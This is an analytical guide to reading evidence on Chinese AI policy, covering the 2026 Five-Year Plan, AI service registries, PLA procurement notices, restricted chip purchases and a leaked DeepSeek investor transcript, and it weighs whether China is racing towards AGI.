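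The verb the plan uses with the term matters more here than the term itself. The plan calls for "decisive breakthroughs" in key core technologies, but for exploration of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, with no date or sum of money attached. Costigan also compared the plan with the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year and doesn't mention the term. She infers that Beijing considers the technology worth pursuing over several years but not urgent. The title of an online discussion of the same phrase, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, is accurate if the term means AGI, but it makes half a sentence in a 140-page document sound like an announcement.

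### A speech and a minister's article

Xi Jinping, China's highest-ranking leader, gave a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, quotes his call to "forestall loss of control". Xi also urged laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control.

China's ambassador to the United Nations had already spoken in 2023 of preventing risks beyond human control and of being able to press a stop button. The more important change was that Xi now made the point himself, whereas the premier had given the address at the Shanghai conference in 2025. But Xi was speaking to an international audience, and a speech doesn't oblige companies to do anything. A regulation that makes developers test for loss of control, with an office to check the results, would be better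 evidence.

It helps to compare what Xi tells other audiences. In April 2025 he addressed a Politburo study session. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) explains that an outside expert leads a discussion for the leadership at these sessions. According to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi stressed Chinese superiority in AI and better domestic chips and software, but also called for laws and risk monitoring. The official headline was a call to orient AI towards applications. Xi therefore expressed concern about risk to both audiences, but his emphasis on coming out ahead is easier to find in what he told the Politburo.

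Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI on 13 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that he warned that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political system and ideology. He predicted that people would use faked recordings to spread political rumours, and named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as tools that make it easier to turn software flaws into weapons.

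Xi and Chen warned about different AI risks. Xi spoke of people losing control of AI. The dangers that the Associated Press lists from Chen's article come largely from people using AI against the state, as one would expect from the head of an intelligence and security service. Grouping both warnings under "AI safety" would suggest more agreement between Chen and foreign safety researchers than his words support. The article is good evidence of what his ministry worries about, but weaker evidence of what the State Council will do.

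### Tracing a regulation back to its sources

The steps so far work forward from a text. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, works back from finished regulations to the events, people and debates that shaped them. He describes the process as a funnel. Public scandals and the Party's ideology enter at the wide end. Think tanks, academics and government advisers then argue over what to do, and ministries turn some of the ideas into rules.

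The rule on "deep synthesis", China's official term for deepfakes and similar content, shows why this is useful. Sheehan's later study for the Carnegie Endowment traces it to face-swap videos that had caught the Chinese public's attention years before the rule took effect. Between 2017 and 2020, as concern spread through the bureaucracy, regulators took stopgap measures against particular applications and asked policy analysts and technical bodies close to the government to study further options. The cause was domestic, and most of the work was over before ChatGPT came out, but the rule could easily be mistaken for a response to ChatGPT because it took effect two months after the release, in January 2023.

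The development of the 2023 generative AI rules is even easier to trace, because both the strict April draft and the softer July version are public. Singer and Sheehan report that many of the specific changes scholars had proposed in articles and at roundtables appeared in the final text. A standards committee tied to the internet regulator then drafted detailed requirements that gave companies a clearer idea of how to comply. The title of an analysis by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", summed up the mood.

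A proposal that matches the final regulation may not have influenced it. If twenty professors each suggest a few changes to a draft, some of the suggestions will match what officials had already decided. To account for this, an analyst can also list the proposals that officials ignored and check whether the authors whose proposals matched advise the ministry concerned. Private lobbying, like Baidu's in 2023, leaves much less evidence, so the method works best for regulations that officials allow people to debate. Sheehan hopes it will also help predict the next rule, since knowing who shaped the last one helps analysts choose whose articles to read now.

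### Common misreadings

People often mistake a scholar's opinion for policy. In February 2025, *People's Daily* published *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* by Gao Wen, who directs Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and once briefed Xi on AI. ChinaTalk's believer quotes Gao's statements that the world is moving from weak to strong AI and that AI is a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between great powers. These statements are worth noticing because a well-connected scientist made them in the Party's newspaper. But Gao cannot instruct a ministry, and as the head of a large AI laboratory he has his own reasons to call AI strategic.

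Ambitions are also easy to report as achievements. In the guide to its 2025 call, the industry ministry asks for a Chinese training chip at least 90 per cent as fast as the world's advanced ones by 2027. In a headline this could become "China's chips to match Nvidia's by 2027", although Huawei's newest chip has half the peak speed of an Nvidia chip from 2022. Even when a target is met, the programme may not be the reason. DeepSeek came close to the best American models in January 2025, as the ministry had hoped some Chinese company would, but that doesn't show that the ministry's 2023 call helped.

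Readers can easily mistake a large, round target for a budget. The 2017 plan includes a figure of 1 trillion yuan, which OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* correctly lists as the target size of the AI industry by 2030. That target covers what companies produce, and the government never promised to spend that amount. ChinaTalk's sceptic estimates that spending on the "AI megaproject" of those years was only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

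In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in financing for AI over five years. The financing included loans, bonds and leasing, which borrowers have to pay for, and it also covered robotics, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis. Adding it to the 1 trillion yuan sales target would combine a target with a bank's lending plan, and neither figure shows how much the state has spent on AI.

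## Using registries, tenders, company filings, interviews and leaks

Chinese officials write plans and speeches for an audience that often includes foreigners. Other Chinese records exist because somebody needed a permit, a supplier or an investor. A company that files a chatbot with the internet regulator is unlikely to care what American officials think of the entry. But it may have other reasons to exaggerate, such as getting a city subsidy, so researchers should check these records as carefully as they check speeches.

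### The register of AI services

Since 2023, companies have had to file generative AI services with regulators before offering them to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the entries, which anyone can copy into a spreadsheet. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* describes one such spreadsheet, which the consultancy Trivium China posted in April 2025. It lists each tool's registration number, approval date, name, company, province, function and intended users (businesses or consumers). Analysts then have to find out who owns each company, which has become harder for foreigners since the commercial databases blocked foreign users.

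*China's AI Landscape*, published in ChinaTalk by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, tests the idea that the Chinese government is directing a national sprint towards AGI. It uses more than 6,000 entries, up to November 2025, from two official lists. One covers generative AI services, including both new models and products that run on somebody else's model. The other covers "deep synthesis" algorithms, the individual functions that produce text, pictures, sound or video.

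Private companies filed most of the models, and most of the products built on existing models, throughout the period. State-owned companies had few entries. The computer maker Inspur had seven models, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Public hospitals introduced five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks seven customer service assistants. Civil engineers at Tongji University made CivilGPT for their discipline.

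The leading developers also had different aims. DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on general language models, and their founders have talked publicly about AGI. Alibaba filed many tools for online shopping, and Tencent filed many for entertainment. The four biggest technology companies all offered virtual people, which can present products in live broadcasts at any hour.

Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for over 80 per cent of the models and products. Local governments there pay companies to file. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) in 2025, and dozens of cities offer at least 500,000 yuan. Qian concludes that private companies lead the industry and that competition between local governments shapes it more than any central plan does.

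These rewards make the number of entries a risky measure of progress. A company that adapts a free model to answer questions about hotel bookings adds one entry to its city's total, just as DeepSeek adds one to Hangzhou's. Later versions of a model usually don't get their own entry. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one. The register misses most of what the best developers did in 2025, when they were improving models they had already filed.

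Most of Qian's 6,000 entries must be single functions from the deep synthesis list, so it would also be wrong to report that China has 6,000 AI models. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing and local regulators had registered 435 applications that use filed models, a total of 1,183, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* had counted 3,739 tools in April 2025, with the number growing by 250 to 300 a month. At that rate, the total would have reached 5,500 to 5,800 by November. Trivium thought only 1,104 of its tools were likely to be advanced or foundational.

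Qian compares the local rewards with an estimate of under $300,000 for training DeepSeek R1, but warns that the estimate discounts the cost of compute. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours to train. Even at a dollar an hour, that training would have cost more than nine times the R1 estimate. A reward of 5 million yuan could change a small company's plans but would hardly matter to a frontier developer.

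Researchers can use filing dates to infer who was reacting to whom. Filings of products built on existing models jumped about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and filings of new models jumped about six months after. Regulators take two or three months to review such products and two to five months to review new models. Many companies must therefore have responded to R1, a Chinese competitor's model, by finishing their products within weeks of its release.

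The register is better evidence that the market is crowded than that there is no central plan. It covers only services for the Chinese public, so it omits military systems, companies' internal tools and unreleased research models. It would also omit any secret state AGI project. Counting developers ignores their resources. If two developers out of ten pursued AGI but had half of the compute, a count would still make AGI look like a minority interest.

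### What the Chinese military buys

Chinese military units publish notices for some of their purchases. A request for proposals describes what a unit wants, and an award notice lists the winner and usually the price. In 2021 CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Most were private technology companies founded after 2010.

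*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou 2025), CSET's current study of suppliers, uses award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The researchers searched for keywords, then had language models decide which notices concerned AI and extract the bidders, winners and prices. They checked a sample by hand. The final set had 2,857 notices, a small fraction of the military procurement documents published in those years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, 338 of which won at least two. The researchers looked up who owned these 338 on the organisations' websites and in business registers.

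| Type of supplier, among the 338 | Contracts | Share of contracts | Total value | Share of value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | about 410 | 26% | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 764 | 48% | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | 26% | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,000 |

Companies without reported state ownership make up 72 per cent of the repeat suppliers, which fits the finding of 2021. They won nearly half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the money, counting only notices that give a price. The number of contracts won by state-owned companies was calculated from their average price and the share of their notices that lack one. The two largest winners were the state's Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose institutes and affiliates won 92 contracts, and CETC,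 a state-owned electronics group, which won 90. Writers could therefore cite this study to argue either that private companies are taking over Chinese military AI or that the old arms makers are keeping control.

Companies with "no reported state ownership" can still have ties to the state. The most successful company in that group, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It was a subsidiary of the speech recognition firm iFlytek until 2021, and its later owners reportedly included iFlytek executives. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many companies in the group almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

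The category of AI is also broad, including drones, virtual reality platforms, logistics systems, smart manufacturing and language models. The study reports that notices rose by 16 per cent between May–December 2023 and the same months of 2024, but a rise from 1,039 to 1,249 is 20 per cent. The total value rose more slowly, by 12.5 per cent.

The study uses only public documents, so it misses classified purchases. An army has good reason to keep some contracts secret, because a notice can reveal which weapon the army is building, what it lacks and which supplier a foreign government might want to sanction. McFaul and colleagues add that a company that wins a public contract may later get access to contracts that are open only to invited bidders or go to a single supplier.

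The notices that list prices add up to $535.5 million over two years. If China's military budget were $300 billion a year, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of the budget for those two years, so the total is useless as an estimate of what the PLA spends on AI.

The missing contracts probably also distort the picture of who the suppliers are. A follow-up study, CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, found that requests for proposals were strikingly explicit. PLA units asked for gait recognition, tools to recover deleted data, and ways to make and detect deepfakes. CSET thinks the PLA is so specific because it wants to reach commercial companies outside the traditional arms industry. The PLA has less need to advertise to arms makers it has worked with for decades.

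Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the PLA. That finding could be misleading if the PLA publishes more of its contracts with private companies than with state-owned ones. For example, if it signed 100 AI contracts with each group but published 90 of the private contracts and 30 of the state-owned ones, private companies would appear to have won three-quarters of the contracts when they had won half.

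### Restricted chips in university purchases

Tenders can also show where equipment ends up. For Reuters, Baptista (2026) checked public tender documents from 2025 and early 2026 and found four universities that had bought Supermicro servers containing restricted AI chips. Two of them, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University in Beijing, have links to the PLA and are on an American export blacklist. Harbin bought a system with eight Nvidia A100s in July 2025, and Beihang announced in March 2026 that it had bought a workstation with four.

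Baptista could not establish how the servers had reached the universities. Chinese buyers could get A100s legally until October 2022, so a seller in 2026 might have had a smuggled server or one that had been in the country for years. The notices are good evidence that universities with military ties can still get these chips, but they don't show that anyone broke the rules recently.

Tenders also can't show how many restricted chips are in China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, while estimates of smuggled chips run to several hundred thousand. Large commercial buyers of smuggled chips don't have to publish tenders. The 56 chips cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, and were part of larger contracts worth millions, so a search of contract titles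 alone would probably have missed them.

Other mistakes come from treating a connection or a call for bids as a purchase. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners had won bids to supply organisations blacklisted for military ties, but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products. Baptista found two more universities that had called for bids on similar servers, but could not tell whether they ever got them.

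### Research papers and prospectuses

CSET has also searched Chinese research from 2018 to 2022 for work that could lead to AGI. Papers are good evidence of what a country's scientists know how to do and which institutes employ them. But the result depends on which topics the researchers count as leading to AGI. They will find a much larger AGI effort if they include brain-computer interfaces and robot hands than if they include only very large language models. Running the same search on American papers would show whether the Chinese result is unusual. A paper on general intelligence also doesn't show that the government wanted the work, since a university can publish one without any minister having asked for it.

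A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish a prospectus telling investors what it earns and loses, how it spends its money and what could ruin the business. Auditors check the accounts. The prospectuses that Z.ai and MiniMax published before their share sales in Hong Kong therefore show their finances better than any interview could. An analyst can use them to compare each company's spending on compute with its revenue and estimate how long its cash will last.

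A warning in the section on risks that export controls could harm the business is not evidence that they already have, because lawyers list every danger they can think of so that investors can't complain later. Listed companies are also an unusual group, and unlisted ones that matter a great deal to Chinese AI, such as ByteDance and Huawei, have published no such document.

### Asking people

Interviewers can ask about motives, which tenders and prospectuses don't explain. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave two long interviews to the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, in May 2023 and July 2024. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) recounts how Liang described his stock of chips growing from one to 100 in 2015, then to 1,000 in 2019 and later to 10,000. He said his main motive was curiosity, though many people assumed there was a hidden business reason. In 2024 he said DeepSeek's goal was AGI.

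Both interviews took place before R1 made Liang famous, when he had less reason to consider how his words would sound in Beijing or Washington. But he was hiring, and talk of curiosity and AGI attracts researchers. Interviewees are also not a representative sample, because journalists are less likely to interview someone who dismisses AGI and sells software to hospitals.

Researchers can meet people to interview at events such as the annual AI conference in Shanghai, or in unofficial dialogues between Chinese and foreign experts. The main advantage over reading documents is being able to ask follow-up questions. For example, when someone uses the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a researcher can ask whether they mean artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. But organisers decide whom to invite, and some guests will have to account to their employers for what they said. If ten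 Chinese experts at a meeting on AI risk all say they worry about losing control of AI, that is weak evidence that engineers who did not attend share the worry.

A survey can reach people who don't attend such meetings, but its value depends on how many answer. Suppose a researcher writes to 1,000 Chinese AI scientists, 100 reply, and 60 of those expect AGI within 20 years. That is 60 per cent of respondents, but the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6 to 96 per cent, depending on the 900 who didn't reply. Staff at sensitive laboratories have the most reason to ignore a foreign questionnaire, so the missing answers may well differ from those received. A survey that doesn't give its response rate should carry little weight in a comparison of the two countries.

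### The leaked DeepSeek meeting

In July 2026 a 42-page PDF spread across the Chinese internet. It was presented as the transcript of a meeting on 20 May, during DeepSeek's first sale of shares to outsiders, at which Liang talked to investors for nearly four hours. If genuine, it is a rare record of how the head of a leading Chinese laboratory talks in private.

Liang reportedly told the investors that DeepSeek works only on what he considers the main line towards AGI, and that consumer and business products are by-products. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) sets out the stages he expects. Last year's was step-by-step reasoning, and this year's is agents. Next comes continual learning, in which models keep learning as they are used. Such models could then develop their own successors, and robots would follow. According to an English translation by the consultancy Momentum Works (2026),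 he added that nobody had yet made continual learning work. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

According to the minutes of the meeting seen by Zhang (2026, *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*), DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their computing power. The company wanted to narrow the gap to three to six months. Liang reportedly said that the largest models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, roughly ten times as many as China's best. The sale had raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), but DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that size even if it spent all the money on compute.

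The lag of 12 to 18 months is longer than outside testers had found. That spring, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Liang may have been counting American models that were not yet on sale. He was also raising money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to describe a large gap and blame it on a lack of compute.

Liang's explanation of the gap was not entirely consistent either. In the minutes, he attributes all differences in talent, models and applications to compute. But in the questions and answers, he says that DeepSeek's main weakness in post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful one, is a lack of high-quality labelled data. Half of its core researchers were labelling data, and neither money nor chips limited how fast the labelling could go.

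### Testing the transcript

According to a note in the PDF, speech recognition software transcribed an audio file and AI then edited the text, without marking who was speaking. 姚 searched Chinese and foreign websites for the recording and did not find it. DeepSeek has neither confirmed nor denied the document.

Many readers accepted the transcript because it sounded like Liang. 姚 thinks that should make people more careful, because a founder's well-known way of talking is easy to imitate. The passages that don't fit Liang's image are better evidence that the transcript is real. In 2024 he had described a company without hierarchy, where people divide up the work naturally. In the transcript, he admits that some departments now need a fairly strict hierarchy because too much wasn't getting done. A forger who wanted to please Liang's admirers would probably have left that out.

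The strongest evidence that the PDF is genuine comes from people who knew of the meeting independently. ChainCatcher described a four-hour online meeting in mid-May, with two places for each investor and Liang speaking first. Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* cites a source who said that Liang repeatedly told investors at an online meeting that month that he was committed to AGI. Both reports came out before the PDF, so they cannot have been based on it, although a forger could have read them. After the PDF appeared, institutions that had invested in DeepSeek told 李 and 温 that its content was genuine.

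DeepSeek's behaviour is also consistent with the leaked text being genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the company suspended its next share sale, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments. A forgery could have frustrated him too, but the obvious response to a forgery would have been to deny it. The suspension also makes it less likely that DeepSeek leaked the text itself. HK01's *DeepSeek不做｢更賺錢｣的公司 梁文峰四小時投資人會議講了甚麼* reports that some people in China suspected investors of spreading the text to promote the sale.

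Some of the numbers can be checked against each other. Liang reportedly sets prices so that equipment pays for itself in ten months, and calls this a sixfold return. That is correct if a server lasts five years, or 60 months. DeepSeek had published a calculation in February 2025 in which profit was 545 per cent of costs, so income was about six and a half times costs. The match shows that whoever produced the reported numbers understood the business, but anyone could have read the published calculation.

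Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tested Liang's reported claim that four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's newest. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 chips. Cunningham estimates that the ratio is about right for running finished models, but that training frontier models would take eight to ten Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. The 16,000 chips would then do the work of 4,000 Nvidia chips when running models, but only 1,600 to 2,000 when training them. An investor who applied the four-to-one ratio to training would overestimate the chips' capacity by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

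The transcript is therefore probably genuine in substance, but individual words and numbers in it are unreliable. In the Momentum Works translation, an investor asks about catching up to the "MILES/office level" in coding. Liang answers that "office" is fairly certain but "MIS" is only a goal. The translator explains in a note that Miles is DeepSeek's own training software, but it makes little sense for DeepSeek to try to catch up with its own software. The speakers probably meant Anthropic's models Mythos and Opus, and the transcription software got both names wrong. If so, Liang was telling investors that DeepSeek was fairly certain to reach the level of Opus but might not reach that of Mythos.

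The versions also differ on how much compute DeepSeek has. Zhang reports the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, while HK01 reports 20,000 H100-equivalents. The H series includes the much weaker H20, and 20,000 of those would equal only 3,000 H100s in peak speed. In both versions, most of the compute had arrived within the previous two months, so DeepSeek must have built its earlier models with much less.

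### What one founder can show about the state

The transcript is good evidence of DeepSeek's goals. Liang privately told investors much the same thing about AGI that he had told the press two years earlier, and he put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the sale. It is therefore hard to argue that nobody important in Chinese AI takes AGI seriously.

It is much weaker evidence of what the government wants. An investor asked whether DeepSeek could learn from Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory. In the Momentum Works translation, Liang replies that DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, has to support itself, because "the government won't give me a single cent". 姚 quotes the words just before this remark and a passage soon after it but omits the remark, so someone who relied on that article would not know that Liang had mentioned the government.

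The remark is also not literally true of the company's funding, because a state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, was among the investors in the same sale. Liang may have meant that nobody would rescue DeepSeek if it ran out of money. According to ChinaTalk, he was probably reassuring investors that he would manage their money soundly. ChinaTalk also warns against taking him at his word, given the Communist Party's power over a small laboratory.

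The state fund's investment doesn't settle the matter either, because the fund may have wanted to bring AGI closer, to support a company that helps Huawei improve its chips, or to own part of a valuable business. Liang wasn't on the fund's investment committee, and the transcript contains nothing about the fund's reasons.

Liang reportedly said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek fewer chips than it sold to the bigger internet companies, which bears on how the state treats DeepSeek. If Beijing had chosen DeepSeek to lead a national effort to build AGI, one would expect it to get priority. But Liang also said that the bigger companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The transcript also doesn't show whether any official influenced the allocation.

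Liang also complained that China has far too many companies building basic models, which spreads resources thinly, and he expected only three or four to remain in real competition. His complaint is consistent with the crowded market Qian found in the register. Liang has an interest in seeing his competitors give up, but he knows the industry from the inside.

Researchers could check several of these statements against a prospectus. Before the leak, DeepSeek had begun preparing to list its shares on a stock exchange, though ChinaTalk reports that Liang has since postponed the plan. If the company publishes one, the accounts should show how much it spends on compute and whether it has received government grants.

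## Judging whether China is racing towards AGI

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to first settle what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. DeepSeek's founder, for example, wants to build AGI, but he doesn't decide what China does. Use of the term isn't evidence of a race either, since a bar in Shanghai calls itself the "AGI Bar" as a joke about the hype. Most of the serious disagreement is about the central government, because competing companies might pursue AGI whatever Beijing wanted.

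### Four explanations

Some analysts think Beijing is pursuing AGI and deployment together. Matthew Johnson, writing for Jamestown Foundation, calls them "two inseparable pillars". He argues that breakthroughs in general models would give the Party control over a crucial technology, while deployment brings growth and political legitimacy. In his view, an official who talks only about factories may still want AGI. CSET also thinks China is pursuing both, and says it is trying several routes to AGI, including language models, brain-inspired systems and robots. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes many Chinese scientists who doubt that language models are enough to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares China's progress on language models to climbing Everest when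 the goal is the Moon. Deployment could even be a route to AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a Wuhan trial of AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings, and plans to extend the trial nationwide.

Others think the state mainly wants AI to be widely adopted and leaves AGI to a few ambitious laboratories. In The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon. They say the leadership wants AI to help the economy move beyond cheap exports, and they saw no sign of a major investment in an AGI project like the Manhattan Project. Rinehart's *China’s AI Strategy* (2025) draws much the same conclusion from Xi's Politburo session of April 2025. The official aims for 2030 in RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) are economic: an AI industry worth $100 billion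 and more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a congressional committee, states flatly that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal.

Beijing may also want to race but lack the chips. Rinehart recounts that an audience member at a Washington event asked why Xi, if he had heard what American laboratories predict, didn't find their lead nearly intolerable. Perhaps he does, but can't yet do much about it. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas takes the viewpoint of a Chinese planner and expects China to gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to keep up with the American ones, even if the national total stays far behind.

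The last possibility is that a programme exists and outsiders haven't found it. Harithas suggests that China could put large clusters in aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near the Three Gorges Dam, where their power use would look normal. The United States might then learn of major advances one to two years late. Harithas doesn't report that anyone has found such a site.

### What one would expect to see

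People who hold these views state only some of what the views imply, but the rest is fairly easy to infer. The table compares these implications with the public evidence up to early December 2026.

| Evidence | AGI alongside deployment | Diffusion, with AGI left to some labs | A race if chips allowed | A hidden programme | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Large, lasting funds for several routes to AGI | Money spread over many industries | Heavy spending on chips first | Ordinary public budgets, with secret spending elsewhere | Broad AI and chip funds, but no large budget for AGI alone |
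| Pooling of chips | Priority for labs working on AGI | Chips spread among many companies | Scarce chips go to one lab, and Beijing accepts good foreign chips | Chips go missing from the commercial market | Chips scattered, and Nvidia's H200 in effect blocked |
| Secrecy | Tighter control of the best models | Open weights, to encourage use | Openness until China catches up | Known labs stay open while key people and sites disappear from view | Most leading labs still publish weights, but travel curbs and draft export licences |
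| Regulation | Rules that steer frontier work | Rules on content, and help with adoption | Top developers allowed to skip the queue | Normal rules in public, exemptions in private | Softer rules since 2023, but reviews of new models still take months |
| Official language | AGI named as a goal, with dates | Productivity and industry | Catching up and self-reliance | Modest or misleading targets | Mostly industry and self-reliance, with AGI named but no date |

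Much of the most often quoted evidence fits all four explanations. In ChinaTalk's 2025 debate, the believer cites the $47 billion third round of China's semiconductor fund, and the sceptic replies that economic or military concerns could equally justify it. Travel curbs on researchers would protect trade secrets in all four cases. The national chip count doesn't help distinguish between the explanations either, because Zakaria's range for the end of 2025 is three million H100-equivalents wide and a secret cluster of 100,000 would not show up in it.

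China's plan to pool computing power is weaker evidence of a race towards AGI than it sounds. RAND describes a national network that links public and private data centres, and CSIS gives its target as 300 exaflops by 2025. Training a frontier model requires chips that work closely together, so a network that lends capacity to users all over the country suits diffusion at least as well as a race. Harithas suggests that the target could have been a feint, ambitious enough to look serious but too modest to alarm Washington. But targets can't be evidence of ambition if high and low ones both count as signs of it.

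Official language is also a poor guide to what laboratories are doing. Qian gives two examples in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that a system that feeds its own experience back into training had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax reported that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. American laboratories would call such work a step towards self-improving AI, but the institute presented it as part of AI Plus and MiniMax barely discussed the idea. Qian also finds that scientists who want AGI describe their research in whatever terms the latest state programme uses. A good deal of AGI research therefore appears under "AI Plus" and looks like industrial policy, so a search for "AGI" would miss some of it.

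### Choices between AGI and something else

The explanations are easier to tell apart when Beijing has to choose between priorities. Researchers agree that the Chinese state funds some AGI research and a great deal of AI deployment, but they disagree about which it would favour if it couldn't have both.

The best test case so far is Nvidia's H200 chip, which Washington allows to be sold to China but Beijing has in effect kept out. If only a lack of chips were keeping China from racing, we would expect Beijing to let them in. Beijing may be protecting Huawei's sales so that China can make its own chips later. That would fit a plan to race in the 2030s, but not a belief that AGI is a few years away and that the first country to reach it will win.

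Beijing's use of the chips it already had also counts against the chip-shortage explanation, at least for 2025. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an estimate that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Harithas, who takes the Chinese threat more seriously, also thought China had enough for a cluster as large as xAI's in Memphis, then among the biggest in the world. No cluster of that size became publicly known. The chip-shortage explanation is stronger now, because American clusters have grown. In comparing SpaceX's Colossus 2 with Horinger, Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Matching it would take between a fifth and a quarter of all the compute that Chinese companies could use in 2026, including what they rented abroad.

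Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different direction of Chinese developers to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. If a company builds a small model for factories, one can't tell from the model whether the company lacked chips or wanted factory customers. How scarce chips are allocated is more informative, and Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek did not get priority for Huawei's chips.

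Chinese regulators have had to choose between speed and control. Baidu had a demonstration version of its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for permission to release it to the public. The sceptic takes this delay as a sign that China was not racing. It is reasonable evidence that China was not racing to deploy chatbots, but weaker evidence that it was not racing towards AGI, because a company can keep training its next model while it waits for a licence.

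The openness of Chinese models seems to be weak evidence that China is pursuing diffusion rather than racing towards AGI. Publishing a model's weights lets rivals learn from it, so a government that thought its laboratories were close to a decisive breakthrough would be unlikely to allow it. But a government that wanted to race and was behind might allow it, because American laboratories have less to learn from a weaker model. Openness would be stronger evidence if it continued after a Chinese laboratory took the lead.

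None of these tests works well against CSET's version of the argument. If AGI might come from robots or brain research, the absence of a giant cluster matters less. But counting all robotics and brain research as AGI work would make almost any science budget seem to confirm the argument. Hannas and colleagues searched for Chinese papers that link AGI with language models, kept the 63 relevant ones, and picked out 24 that address the models' shortcomings. These papers show that Chinese scientists are looking for other methods, as scientists in other countries are.

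Johnson's version is easier to test because it included a forecast, made in October 2025. Johnson expected more prescriptive targets for compute, model capability and agent deployment in the short run, and new national programmes for large models in the medium term. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 was an obvious place for a capability target, but it set none for AGI. The forecast period is not over, but so far the forecast has been more accurate about deployment than about AGI.

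### ChinaTalk's verdict after the events of 2026

In 2025, ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic in the debate, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, no central push to build it, and enormous funding gaps between Chinese and American laboratories. It accepted that some founders meant what they said about AGI. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin had called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Baidu's chief executive, by contrast, thought the best AI was still far from AGI.

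The believer's best argument was that DeepSeek had changed things. Within weeks of R1's release, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. The sceptic answered that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the government promised applications in its work report that spring. A year later the state had gone somewhat further. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Qian thinks "AGI" is the right translation because the plan lists general-purpose models separately. But the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI is coming soon.

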